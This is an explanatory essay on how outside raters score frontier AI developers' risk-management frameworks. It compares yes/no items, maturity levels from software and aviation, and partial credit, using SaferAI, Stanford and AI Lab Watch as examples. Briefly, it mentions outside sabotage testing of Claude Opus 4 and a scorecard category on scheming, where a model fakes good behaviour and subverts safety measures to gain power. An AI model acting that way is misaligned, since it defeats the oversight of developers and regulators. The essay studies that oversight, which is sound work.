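# Maturity levels and partial credit in ratings of frontier AI developers' risk management

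## What is being rated, and the choice between yes/no items and expert judgment

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since September 2023 some of them have published policies on how they will find, measure and limit catastrophic risks from those models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or acting outside its developer's control. These policies are generally called safety frameworks, though Anthropic calls its own a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more made the same promise later. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025),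 a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

Several outside groups now score these frameworks, or score the companies' safety practice more broadly. Some use yes/no items, where a company either meets a condition or doesn't. Others ask experts to read the evidence and give a grade. Some designs fall in between, using ordered, written levels or giving partial credit when a condition is partly met. A yes/no item is easy for someone else to check but can miss whether a practice is any good. An expert can take quality into account, but the resulting grade is hard to check. The in-between designs are meant to capture quality and still be easy to check, but it is not obvious that they do.

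### What frameworks contain and what outsiders can see

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) divides a framework's contents into four parts, borrowed from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Risk identification covers which harms the company looks for and how a model could cause them. Risk analysis sets a risk tolerance, the maximum risk the company will accept, and turns it into if-then rules for how strong protections must be once tests show that a model has reached a certain capability. OpenAI's framework works roughly this way. A model that crosses its "High" capability threshold needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the associated risk before OpenAI deploys it.

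Risk treatment consists of the protections themselves: security against theft of the model, filters and monitoring against misuse, and evidence that the model will not cause harm on its own. Governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, who audits the process, and what the public is told.

A framework is a set of promises. Outsiders mostly depend on model reports (also known as model cards or system cards) for evidence of what a company actually did. Developers publish these reports alongside a new model to describe its testing. Outsiders can also use blog posts, policy pages and answers to questionnaires, but nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies.

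A company's rank can depend on which of these documents the rater reads. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI read only frameworks. They reason that a framework is a standing commitment, while a model report may describe something the company did once, and that large companies would otherwise gain from publishing more. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts practice outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

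Ratings of developers' risk management frameworks matter more now that the frameworks have legal weight. In the EU, developers of the most advanced models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires a framework. The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

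### One commitment, scored four ways

Raters break risk management down into criteria, each a single practice or commitment that they score separately. One example is a commitment to have outsiders test a model before release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that outside testers can help confirm that a developer's own tests measure what they should. The EU Code requires outside testing unless the model has already been shown to be comparably safe or the developer cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, the Code asks for independent evaluators with relevant expertise and adequate access, which can include access to the model's internal activations and to versions with the fewest safety mitigations.

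Imagine two companies. Company A's framework commits it to having a named consultancy test its models before every major release. The consultancy gets the same access as a paying customer, and Company A decides what to publish. Company B's framework says only that it "may" invite outside testers before a release. When it does, the testers get a version of the model without safeguards and can publish their findings without asking permission.

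| Scoring design | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no: does the company commit to outside testing before release? | Yes | No |
| Elements met, out of five | 3 | 3 |
| Described scale, 0 to 4 | 2 | 1 |
| One expert's grade | C | B− |

The yes/no item distinguishes only between "will" and "may". Its strength is checkability, the degree to which another person with the same evidence can confirm or refute a score. Anyone who doubts Company A's "yes" can look for the sentence in the framework.

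Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index consists of yes/no items about what developers disclose. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which scores the company's disclosures about its Claude 4 models, gives Anthropic 0 on the item about outside evaluation before release. That item requires developers to disclose the terms of the evaluators' engagements, such as who controls publication. Anthropic had named its outside testers, among them Apollo Research and the American and British government AI institutes, but had not disclosed those terms. It got the point on the next item, which covers only the parties contracted to evaluate risks.

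So a company with several named testers can get the same 0 as a company that reveals nothing. A developer can even earn the point on the first item by disclosing that no outsider tested its model. That rule is reasonable for an index of transparency, since the developer has been open, but the point is not a sign of safer practice.

Yes/no items also require some judgment about what is enough for a "yes". The Stanford scorers gave Anthropic a point for publishing risk results before and after its safety measures, while noting that it had done so for most, but not all, of them. On another item they refused the point because not every risk evaluation came with public code. Both decisions are defensible, but the first in particular could have gone the other way.

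SaferAI's percentage scores show how much the cut-off for a yes/no item can matter. One of its criteria is whether outsiders replicate or carry out the evaluations that determine a model's risk level. Anthropic scored 50%; OpenAI and Amazon 25%; Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI 10%; and the other five companies 0%. (Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that SaferAI scored.) If any score above zero counted as a yes, seven of the twelve companies would pass. With a cut-off of 25%, three would pass, and with a cut-off of 50%, only Anthropic would. The share of developers "committed to outside evaluation" could therefore be 58% or 8%, based on the same documents.

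Counting elements avoids a single cut-off by asking several smaller questions. The count in the table uses five:

- The commitment is firm.
- Testing takes place before release.
- The framework names the testers or explains how the company chooses them.
- Testers get deeper access than customers.
- Testers can publish without the developer's approval.

Company A meets the first three, and Company B meets the second and the last two. If the criterion is worth ten points, each company gets six. Those six points are partial credit, the share of a criterion's points that a company gets for meeting it in part. AI Lab Watch belongs in this part of the range because its percentage scores give credit for partly met criteria.

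Each element is about as easy to check as a yes/no item, and counting them gives companies credit for partial progress. But two very different arrangements can both score 3 out of 5, and a reader who sees only the total cannot tell them apart. Counting also treats the elements as interchangeable, which they probably aren't. For example, if the consultancy sees the model only with its safeguards switched on, it may learn little about what a thief could do with a stolen copy, and publishing the consultancy's name would not make up for that.

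The described scale orders the possibilities in advance:

- **Level 0:** the framework does not mention outside testing.
- **Level 1:** the framework mentions outside testing as an option or an aim.
- **Level 2:** the company commits to outside testing before every major release, and names the testers or the rule for choosing them.
- **Level 3:** the company meets level 2, gives testers a version without safeguards and lets them publish freely.
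- **Level 4:** the company meets level 3, and its framework states which findings would delay a release.

The text beside each number is a level description, or anchor. The numbers form an ordinal scale, which means their order matters but the distances between them need not be equal. Moving from "may" to "will" might improve safety more than the next step does, or less. Readers can't tell which from the numbers, and they can't conclude that a company at level 4 is twice as safe as one at level 2. SaferAI's ratings use a scale of this general type, with seven described levels from 0% to 100%.

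Unlike the count, the scale reflects a view about which things have to come first. It gives little credit for good terms without a firm commitment, so Company B stays at level 1 despite meeting most of the requirements for level 3. That may be the right decision, and SaferAI makes a similar one when it marks down phrases like "we may consider". But the score no longer shows that Company B's testers, when it has any, get far better conditions than Company A's.

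The wording of a level also involves a trade-off between checkability and relevance. A second reader can look for "a version without safeguards." "Sufficient access" comes closer to what a rater wants to know, but two careful readers could disagree about whether a company provides it. Each term like this can make described levels harder to check, even though they still look like a fixed standard.

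An expert giving a free grade has no such text to follow. The expert in the table might know that Company B has invited a strong laboratory to test each of its last four models, and that Company A's consultancy employs no biologists. None of the five elements covers either fact, but both bear on adequacy, which means whether a practice is good enough for the risk it addresses rather than merely present or described. The expert puts Company B ahead, reversing the order that the yes/no item and the described scale gave. Another expert might think an optional practice deserves a D however well it has gone so far, and they have no agreed wording to settle the disagreement.

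The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgment. Seven reviewers give letter grades to whole domains of practice and choose their own weights. Outside testing is one of many things they consider. The index attributes OpenAI's lead in risk assessment partly to its "diverse engagement with external testing", but readers can't tell how much this contributed to the grade.

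### Mentioned, carried out, good enough

Some of the disagreement between these designs arises because they rate different things. One is whether Company A's framework mentions outside testing, which a rater can check by reading the framework. Another is whether the consultancy then tested the model, which a rater can check from a model report or, better, by hearing from the testers. A third is whether the test was good enough to catch a danger that mattered. To judge that, someone needs to know what the testers tried, what access and time they had, and what the threat looks like.

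A developer's practice can fall short of its written commitments or go beyond them. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. Anthropic, by contrast, described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, meaning deliberate attempts to find unexpected ways a model could cause harm. The framework that SaferAI scored didn't commit to looking for unknown risks this way, and Anthropic got 0% on the criterion. SaferAI explains that older research might reflect a discontinued experiment, which is fair, but it means we can't tell from the 0% whether Anthropic still does this work.

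Even good evidence that a test took place may not show that the test was adequate. The Claude 4 system card, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's report, states that Apollo Research assessed an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage, so an outside reader has to ask how far the findings apply to the model Anthropic released. The US National Nuclear Security Administration also evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, but it shares only high-level metrics and guidance with Anthropic to protect sensitive information. There is good reason for this secrecy, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge the test.

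Stelling and colleagues state that their criteria assess whether a framework describes the required processes, not whether those processes work. A company could commit to outside audits, score well, and then hire auditors without the necessary expertise or independence.

This limit is greater in simple presence tables. METR marks "accountability" as present in all twelve frameworks, so that category does not distinguish between the companies. On SaferAI's criterion for involving external auditors, the same twelve companies range from 0% (NVIDIA) to 90% (G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write). The two results are compatible because METR's category includes internal oversight and stated intentions.

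The same distinction applies to SB 53. It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, which covers mention and execution. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), California law set no substantive standard that a frontier model had to meet before release as of 17 November 2026, so a company could comply in full with a weak framework of its own design. The next day, the state published recommendations, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), that it set baseline standards itself and require companies to undergo independent testing, but these are not yet law.

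## Capability maturity models: levels reached in a fixed order

Software engineers began rating organisations on ordered, written levels in the 1980s. In November 1986 the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Department of Defense, started work on a method for the federal government to assess its software contractors. Much like someone rating an AI developer today, the government could read what a contractor promised but needed to know how the contractor worked.

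Watts Humphrey brought the basic idea to the SEI from IBM, where Ron Radice and colleagues had worked under him to adapt a grid from Philip Crosby's book *Quality Is Free* (1979). The grid describes five stages in how companies take up quality practices. Humphrey added maturity levels, which are ordered stages of organisational practice. An organisation usually reaches each level only after completing the earlier ones. The SEI published a short description and a questionnaire in 1987, but people too often treated the questionnaire as the whole model. A fuller version, the Capability Maturity Model for Software (CMM), followed in 1991. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) revised it after a workshop with about 200 software professionals.

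### Five levels and the rule that orders them

| Level | How the organisation works | Areas it has to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Ad hoc; success depends on individuals | None |
| 2. Repeatable | Tracks cost, schedule and functionality, and can repeat earlier successes on similar projects | Requirements management, project planning, project tracking, subcontract management, quality assurance, configuration management |
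| 3. Defined | Has a documented standard process, which every project adapts and uses | Process focus, process definition, training, integrated management, product engineering, coordination between groups, peer reviews |
| 4. Managed | Measures its process and products and keeps both within numerical limits | Quantitative process management, software quality management |
| 5. Optimizing | Uses those measurements, and trials of new ideas, to keep improving the process | Defect prevention, technology change management, process change management |

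Paulk and colleagues call the eighteen items in the last column key process areas. Each area has written goals, and an organisation satisfies the area only by meeting all of them. It reaches a level only by satisfying every area at that level and below. This is a gating rule, meaning that a failure at one level or criterion blocks a higher result, whatever the other scores. A company could satisfy every level 3 area and still be at level 1 because it manages its subcontractors badly.

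The CMM's key practices are more specific than its goals. For example, one goal of project planning is to document estimates for use in planning and tracking, and one of the matching practices is to estimate the size of the software by a documented procedure. An appraiser can ask to see that procedure, but an organisation may reach the goal some other way, and the appraiser then has to decide whether the alternative works.

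Paulk and colleagues' main argument for the fixed order is that managers who have no control over cost and schedule will drop higher-level practices to meet the deadline when a project gets into trouble. They accept that a level 1 organisation can benefit from some of these practices, such as peer reviews (level 3) or trials of new technology (level 5). For the later steps, they argue that an organisation can't compare measurements across projects until it has a common process, and can't tell whether a change helped while the process still varies widely, because the result may be noise.

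The point about noise is close to a logical requirement. The claim that management discipline must come before engineering discipline is more a generalisation from software contractors and may not hold elsewhere. For example, an AI developer may not need a good process for setting its risk tolerance before it can protect its models well against theft.

Few software organisations had reached levels 4 and 5 by 1993, so Paulk and colleagues called these top levels "relatively unknown territory" and defined them partly by analogy with other industries. Anyone defining a top level for frontier AI developers has a similar problem. Paulk and colleagues also expected progress to be slow, with the move from level 1 to level 2 taking up to several years and each later move about two. A frontier developer can release several generations of models in that time, so its level could stay the same while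 the risk changed a great deal.

### How an appraisal team gathers evidence

The first step in a CMM appraisal is to select a trained team of software professionals. People at the site fill in a questionnaire, and the team uses their answers to decide where to look more closely. The team then visits the site, interviews staff, reads documents and judges whether the organisation meets the goals of each key process area. If the site does something clearly different from the listed practices, the team must record the reasons for its judgment. Finally, it produces a list of strengths and weaknesses and a profile of the areas the organisation has and hasn't satisfied.

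The SEI developed two versions of this procedure. A software process assessment is for an organisation that wants to improve, and it depends on staff talking openly about problems. A software capability evaluation is for a customer choosing or monitoring a contractor, so the team works more like auditors and relies more on written records.

Teams applying the same method can get different results, partly because someone has to decide what counts as the organisation (the whole company, one division or one product line) and which projects to sample. If an AI developer tested the models it sells much more thoroughly than those it uses only internally, its rating would depend on which models the team looked at. Trade secrets and security rules can also prevent a team from getting complete information, much as secrecy limits what outsiders can learn about the government's nuclear evaluations of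 Anthropic's models.

### One level for the organisation or one for each process

A single level is convenient for buyers, but the weakest required area decides it. Many US government contracts require the CMM's successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which also has five levels and extends beyond software to services and purchasing. A contractor that is excellent at everything except configuration management (keeping track of versions and changes) gets the same level 1 as a contractor whose processes are all chaotic, and only the profile of areas shows the difference.

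The alternative is to give each process its own level. This is the approach of ISO/IEC 15504, an international standard for process assessment, and of the 33000 series that is replacing it. In standard 33020, ISO/IEC (2019) sets out six levels:

- **Level 0, incomplete:** the organisation doesn't carry out the process, or the process fails to achieve its purpose.
- **Level 1, performed:** the process achieves its purpose.
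- **Level 2, managed:** the organisation also plans, monitors and adjusts the process, and controls its documents.
- **Level 3, established:** the process follows a defined standard.
- **Level 4, predictable:** the organisation uses measurements to find and correct the causes of variation.
- **Level 5, innovating:** the organisation keeps improving the process in response to change.

Each level above 0 has between one and three process attributes, which are the properties that assessors actually rate. They use a four-point ordinal scale:

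| Rating | Evidence | Achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Not achieved (N) | Little or none | 0% to 15% |
| Partially achieved (P) | Some sign of an approach, and some achievement | Over 15%, up to 50% |
| Largely achieved (L) | A systematic approach and significant achievement, perhaps with some weaknesses | Over 50%, up to 85% |
| Fully achieved (F) | A complete and systematic approach with no significant weaknesses | Over 85%, up to 100% |

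The percentages make the ratings look more precise than they are. ISO/IEC defines a rating as a judgment of how far the organisation has achieved the attribute, so 50% need not come from counting anything. Assessors can rate each expected outcome of a process separately and combine the results, or rate the attribute directly. They must state in their report which method they used.

The German car industry association, VDA, has adapted the standard for software and electronics in cars. Its *Automotive SPICE® Process Assessment / Reference Model* (2026) gives a rule for turning attribute ratings into a level. A process reaches a level when assessors rate every attribute of that level largely or fully achieved, and every attribute of the levels below fully achieved. The model also covers machine learning, including the testing of trained models.

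Suppose assessors look at how a company tests its models and give these ratings:

| Attribute | Belongs to | Achievement | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process performance | Level 1 | 95% | F |
| Performance management | Level 2 | 90% | F |
| Work product management | Level 2 | 45% | P |
| Process definition | Level 3 | 90% | F |
| Process deployment | Level 3 | 90% | F |

The company runs good tests, plans them properly and has a standard procedure that its teams follow. It is weak at work product management, which is the control of test plans, results and other outputs. The average across the five attributes is 82%, and both level 3 attributes have excellent ratings, but the process is at level 1 because level 2 requires at least a "largely" for work product management.

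If the company raises its weak attribute to 51%, the process moves up to level 2. It stays there until the attribute passes 85% and then moves to level 3. The change in one attribute moves the process up two levels, while the average rises only from 82% to about 90%.

Whether level 1 is fair depends on the weakness. If nobody can work out which version of a model produced which test result, the tests may be of little use for deciding whether to release it, and level 1 is fair. If the problem is mostly badly filed test plans, level 1 seems harsh. The rule is the same in both cases, so assessors have to account for the difference when they choose the percentage.

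The standard also puts achieving a process's purpose at the bottom of the scale. A company whose testing only largely achieves its purpose can't get above level 1, however well it documents and manages the work. This helps prevent good paperwork from making up for a poor process, but it depends on how the purpose is defined. In Automotive SPICE, model testing means testing against requirements the company has derived for its own product, so a company can fully achieve the process and still miss a danger that its requirements leave out. As ISO/IEC acknowledges, a high level shows that an organisation is capable of working at that level but doesn't guarantee that it will.

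VDA has assessors examine what the process produced and hear from the people who perform and manage it. Assessors use the indicators as a guide to what to look for, not as a mandatory checklist, and have to take account of things like the organisation's size and the type of product. VDA (2026), a separate volume of guidelines, gives rating advice for every process to make assessments more comparable. Four defined ratings and a strict rule for combining them evidently did not make assessments comparable enough.

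### Present, suitable, operating, effective

Aviation regulators use a scale that runs from whether a practice exists to whether it is adequate. They apply it to safety management systems, the policies and routines that airlines, manufacturers and other aviation organisations use to find and control hazards. The Safety Management International Collaboration Group (SM ICG), whose members include the American and European regulators, published the first version as the *SMS Evaluation Tool* (2012) and the second as the *Safety Management System (SMS) Evaluation Tool* (2019). The tool is still in use, and Papua New Guinea's regulator, CASA PNG, issued its own version, the *SMS Evaluation Tool* (2026), in July 2026.

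Inspectors assess each element of the system using four terms. One element is the level of risk the organisation is willing to accept, which is similar to the risk tolerance in an AI developer's safety framework.

| Step | Definition | Applied to acceptable risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | The organisation has documented the element | It has defined the level of risk it will accept | Manuals and policies |
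| Suitable | The element fits the organisation's size, nature and complexity and the risk of its activity | The criteria are clear and usable, and fit the organisation's circumstances | Documents, read with knowledge of the organisation's work |
| Operating | The element is in use and produces an output | Staff apply the limit in risk assessments | Records and conversations with staff |
| Effective | The element achieves the desired outcome and has a positive effect on safety | Managers routinely use the criteria in decisions and regularly review them | Management decisions and safety results, over repeated reviews |

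An AI developer that published a limit on risk would reach the "present" level. To call the limit suitable, an inspector would have to compare it with what the company's models can do. The limit would be operating once staff had applied it to a real release, and effective if it shaped decisions and made the outcome safer, for example by delaying a model that exceeded it.

"Suitable" is the hardest step to define. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own version of the test. The first edition, EASA's *Management System Assessment Tool* (2017), gave inspectors a written description of every step except "suitable". The second, EASA's *Management System Assessment Tool* (2023), describes suitability for each element, but EASA concedes there that suitability is specific to each organisation and impossible to define for all of them. An inspector can easily check some of the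 descriptions but learns little from doing so. For example, a safety policy is suitable if it is easy to read and the organisation has adapted the content to itself.

The descriptions of "effective" don't entirely solve this problem. Managers could consult their risk limit before every decision and review it every year even if the limit was far too high. The general definition is more demanding. In 2012 an element was effective if it achieved the desired outcome, and by 2019 it also had to have a positive safety impact. That requirement brings the step closer to what a rater wants to know, but it is harder to check, especially where serious accidents are rare and a good record may be partly luck.

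The four steps also have a gating rule. An element must be documented to count as present, and it must be present to count as operating or effective. SM ICG reasons that documentation makes results consistent and repeatable. Inspectors therefore give no credit for an undocumented good practice, much as SaferAI gave Anthropic 0% for open-ended red-teaming that its framework didn't promise. Inspectors can also move back through the steps, since they are supposed to reconsider suitability whenever the organisation or its activities change. A safety framework could likewise stop being suitable when its developer trains a model with a capability that the framework doesn't cover.

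Regulators enforce the lower steps more firmly than the top one. Under SM ICG's guidance, every process must be present and suitable before an organisation gets its first approval. Inspectors later issue a formal finding if a process isn't operating. If it operates but isn't effective, they may suggest improvements but shouldn't issue a finding. EASA makes an exception for organisations that repeatedly ignore signs that their system isn't working.

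The same pattern appears in workshop slides for aircraft design organisations by Bosso, Grama and Boersma (2024) of EASA. To count as compliant by 7 March 2025, an organisation needed a "high" for both "present" and "suitable", which meant that every element had reached that step. It needed only a "medium" for "operating", and there was no threshold for "effective". Organisations have a reason to go further, because regulators can lengthen the inspection cycle for those whose hazard identification, risk controls, change management and compliance monitoring are effective.

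Aviation regulators include adequacy in their scale but don't require the highest level for approval. Organisations must still show more than California's SB 53 requires of AI developers, which is roughly equivalent to "present" and "operating" without "suitable".

### Maturity models for AI

Most maturity models for AI are for organisations that use AI, rather than for the few that train frontier models. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan et al., 2024) proposes a maturity model based on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The approach had precedents in cybersecurity, where NIST had helped the Department of Defense create a maturity certification. Few organisations put the principles of AI ethics into practice, and Dotan and colleagues hoped that a maturity model would help.

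Many of the newer models concern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. *AgentStripes* (2026) proposes a model for grading agents and reviews the others. Two of the models it lists have been applied to real companies. AdversLLM, which scores practices for language-model applications from 0 to 5, has been used to compare two companies, and an interview study by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues placed twelve companies on a six-level scale. The only support for another six-level model, for AI-assisted programming, is one practitioner's four-month experience report.

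The Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model has five levels across twelve domains. Its only validation is a simulation, which, according to *The CASE Framework* (2026), linked higher maturity to fewer risk incidents. This is weak evidence because the result depends on what the simulation's designer assumed about the effects of maturity. None of the agent maturity models that *AgentStripes* examines comes with reported data on how often independent raters assign the same level.

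*The CASE Framework* also criticises these models for measuring whether governance activities exist and how widely an organisation has adopted them, but not whether they are the right activities for the kind of agent involved. In aviation's terms, the models cover "present" and "operating" but leave out "suitable".

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) is more cautious about order. It uses interviews to describe five levels for each of several dimensions, but treats the levels as analytical categories rather than maturity stages. This might be wise, because an organisation that moved up the scale for human oversight would be doing something more advanced but might not be any safer. At level 3, the current default among the organisations in the study, people review the AI's outputs before anyone acts on them. At a higher level, people set the goals and constraints and the AI works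 with limited supervision. None of the interviewees placed their organisation at level 4 or 5, so the top of this scale, like that of the CMM in 1993, describes practices that its creators had hardly seen.

At the other extreme, *The Moral Check* (2026) proposes barring organisations at maturity levels 1 to 3 from putting high-consequence AI models into production. To reach level 4, an organisation would need to score at least 80 on an index and pass a separate gate. A company at 79 would therefore have a strong reason to dispute the scoring or look for the easiest way to gain a point. The proposal would need very reliable raters to work fairly.

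None of this is a maturity model for frontier developers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses readiness for frontier risks in six dimensions, but it compares countries by income group. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that established risk management is still applied to frontier AI in a fairly limited way, which may explain the gap. The nearest equivalent for named frontier developers is the scale that Stelling and colleagues used for SaferAI's ratings. But each criterion on that scale contributes to a weighted total, so a 0% on one doesn't limit the credit for the others the way a failed area would in the CMM.

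### What interviews, records and site visits add

SaferAI's raters also had far less evidence than an appraisal team. They gave Google DeepMind 50% on whether it has an established system for tracking and monitoring risks. Their evidence included the company's statements that it intends to evaluate its most powerful models regularly and will set alert thresholds to flag an approaching danger level. They gave it 0% on whether it has designated people who can advise and challenge management about risk, because the framework doesn't mention any.

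An appraisal team could have asked for the dates and results of the last few evaluations, and whether any had crossed an alert threshold. It could also have asked staff to name the last person who objected to a release and say what happened next. The 0% might be too low if the company has such people but didn't write about them, and the 50% might be too high if the evaluations often run late. EASA has inspectors interview the manager accountable for safety to see whether that person understands the safety policy, and then ask staff how well they know it. This kind of check matters for an AI developer too, because the people who are supposed to apply a well-written policy may not know it.

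The team also has some control over its sample, because it can ask about a project that went badly or a model that the company never released. A rater who works from public documents sees only what the company chose to publish. In the terms used in aviation, these documents can usually show that a practice is present and help the rater judge whether it is suitable, but they are weaker evidence that it is operating and rarely show whether it is effective.

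But better access can make a rating harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can confirm SaferAI's 0% by reading Google DeepMind's framework and finding no mention of people who challenge decisions. If an appraisal team visited the company and changed the score to 75% based on confidential interviews, the new score would probably be more accurate, but readers would have to trust the team unless the company let a second team examine the same evidence.

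## Partial credit for criteria met in part

Under a maturity model, an organisation gets little or no credit for a level it has almost reached, so a small improvement can raise it a whole level. Partial credit makes these jumps smaller, but the rater has to decide how many points a partly met criterion earns, and readers can check the score only as well as they can check that decision.

### Counts, fixed awards and estimates

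Raters can give partial credit in three ways. They can list the elements of a criterion and award points for the share that a company meets, as with Company A's six points out of ten for outside testing. They can also describe a weaker version of the practice in advance and set the points it earns, for example four points for any company that commits to outside testing only for its largest models. Or they can read the evidence and estimate how far the company has met the criterion, without a rule for converting the evidence into a score.

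| How the rater sets the credit | What a second reader can check | What stays open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Count of elements met | Each element, and the addition | Whether the elements deserve equal points |
| Fixed award for a named weaker version | Whether the company's practice fits the description | The size of the award, and practices that the rule doesn't describe |
| Estimate | Whether the evidence exists | The number itself |

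If two raters count elements and get different totals, they can find the element they disagree about and check it against the document. With a fixed award, they can argue about whether four points is too generous, but they only have to settle that once for all companies. If raters estimate the points instead, one who gives six can explain why, but another who would have given four can't show that six is wrong.

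Scoring can involve estimates even when a criterion looks like a yes/no item. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scores features of whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10. One item asks for an explicit statement that non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. The scores were one 10, two 7s and five 0s. A policy either contains such a statement or doesn't, so the 7s presumably reflect the statement's wording or scope. Perhaps those policies mention only one type of agreement. The item's description doesn't define a 7, so even a reader with the policy can't work out why it lost three points.

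### AI Lab Watch and the meaning of 37%

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024. The website lists actions that AI companies could take to improve safety and scores the companies on them. Stein-Perlman (2024) described it in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* as a one-person project with no funding or affiliation. A version with rewritten content replaced the original in May 2025. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores leave out everything the companies have done since.

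Some of the 2024 criteria were fairly specific. One was that a company should keep its most powerful models private or offer them only through an interface it controls, or at least have a specific risk-assessment result that would make it stop releasing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Another was that it should have a process for staff to escalate safety concerns.

An outsider can't always confirm that a developer meets even a specific criterion. After the launch, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic told Stein-Perlman that the company had recently formalised a policy for reporting non-compliance, which wasn't public at the time. Hatfield-Dodds also explained that Anthropic's commitment to evaluate its models every three months continued after deployment, although a drafting error in its policy suggested otherwise. Stein-Perlman raised Anthropic's overall score from 45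 to 48 in response. The new score was probably more accurate, but readers had to take Anthropic's word for part of it. The three-point increase covered several corrections, so it doesn't show how much any one criterion was worth.

The front page of the 2025 version shows scores for whole categories, not for single criteria. In mid-July 2025, AI Lab Watch gave OpenAI 37% for boosting safety research, compared with 68% for Anthropic and 56% for Google DeepMind. The category covers doing research on extreme risks, publishing it, giving outside researchers deep access to models, and mentoring them. A company could score 37% by publishing a lot and giving outsiders nothing, or by doing a little of everything. A mix of full marks and zeros could also produce that score, with no partial credit on any criterion.

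Very low scores are hard to interpret too. In the category on scheming, in which a model fakes good behaviour and subverts safety measures to gain power, five of the seven companies scored exactly 2%. All five may have met the same small criterion in full, or Stein-Perlman may have thought each had met a small part of a larger one.

Changes in a score over time are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's score for misuse prevention was 5% in July 2025 and 9% when Stein-Perlman stopped updating the site. The percentages alone don't show whether OpenAI had improved its protections or Stein-Perlman had reassessed the existing ones.

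Stein-Perlman writes on the site that the scores on particular criteria, and the weights, are "largely judgment calls", and endorses "the words more than the numbers". The site's partial credit is therefore the closest to an estimate, even where the criterion is specific.

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) repeated these doubts about the numbers, and Hatfield-Dodds responded by asking why the site had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute, and that more cautious designs would leave out a lot of real information. One of the site's designers added that numbers help readers find where companies differ most, which would be difficult in a large amount of prose.

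Another commenter thought it was silly to give a score based on guesswork, and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% meant. The defence of the numbers leaves that question open, but it does support using them as a guide to the text. A reader who sees 68% next to 0% has a good reason to click on both cells and read the explanations. There is much less support for comparing a 37% with a 35%, or for treating 37% as a little over a third of what a responsible company would do.

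### Credit for a credible plan

When the site launched in 2024, some of its criteria for deployment required specific protections, such as checking customers' identities before giving them access to a model. One commenter objected that these checks weren't worthwhile for current models, which posed little risk, and that a company couldn't consistently impose them after publishing a model's weights. The commenter suggested giving credit to a company with a credible plan to introduce such protections once its models were powerful enough to need them.

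Stein-Perlman agreed in principle that the criterion on identity checks should accept either the checks themselves or evidence that the company was ready to introduce them, along with a low enough risk threshold for doing so. Stein-Perlman hadn't written it that way because the change wouldn't have affected any company's score at the time.

This proposal would make the criterion fairer, but it would also let companies get points for saying they will do something. Critics especially objected to this for security against theft of model weights. One argued that a company should have to demonstrate its security, and couldn't think of a fully convincing way to demonstrate only the capacity for it. The critic's closest example was a server that had withstood well-resourced professional attackers, which would still support only part of the claim.

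A plan deserves more credit when the company can carry it out quickly and a delay would do limited harm. A company that already has working software for identity checks might be able to switch it on within weeks of a worrying test result. But strong security takes years to build, and a company can't recover a model once someone has copied it.

People can also be inconsistent about which promises should count. One critic of the scorecard complained that it gave too many points for voluntary commitments, which companies can easily break. The same critic was surprised by Microsoft's 1% for risk assessment, partly because Microsoft had promised the White House that it would do this work. The critic also believed that the companies were keeping that promise, but a rater would need evidence of this before giving credit for it.

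A rater can give a promise a fixed amount of credit, smaller than the credit for carrying it out. For identity checks, a rater might give full credit for having them in place, half for a written threshold plus a successful trial, and none for an intention to consider them. A second reader could check whether the threshold and the trial exist, but would still have to judge whether the threshold is low enough.

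Outsiders often can't see the practice at all, which is the harder problem because a rule for partial credit doesn't help if the rater can't find out which version of the practice the company has. In the discussion of *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, a commenter wrote that Google had better information security than OpenAI and Anthropic, and mentioned its use of physical security keys. Stein-Perlman shared the impression but found it hard to capture the quality of a company's security in objective criteria using public information.

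### Fixed deductions for defence contractors

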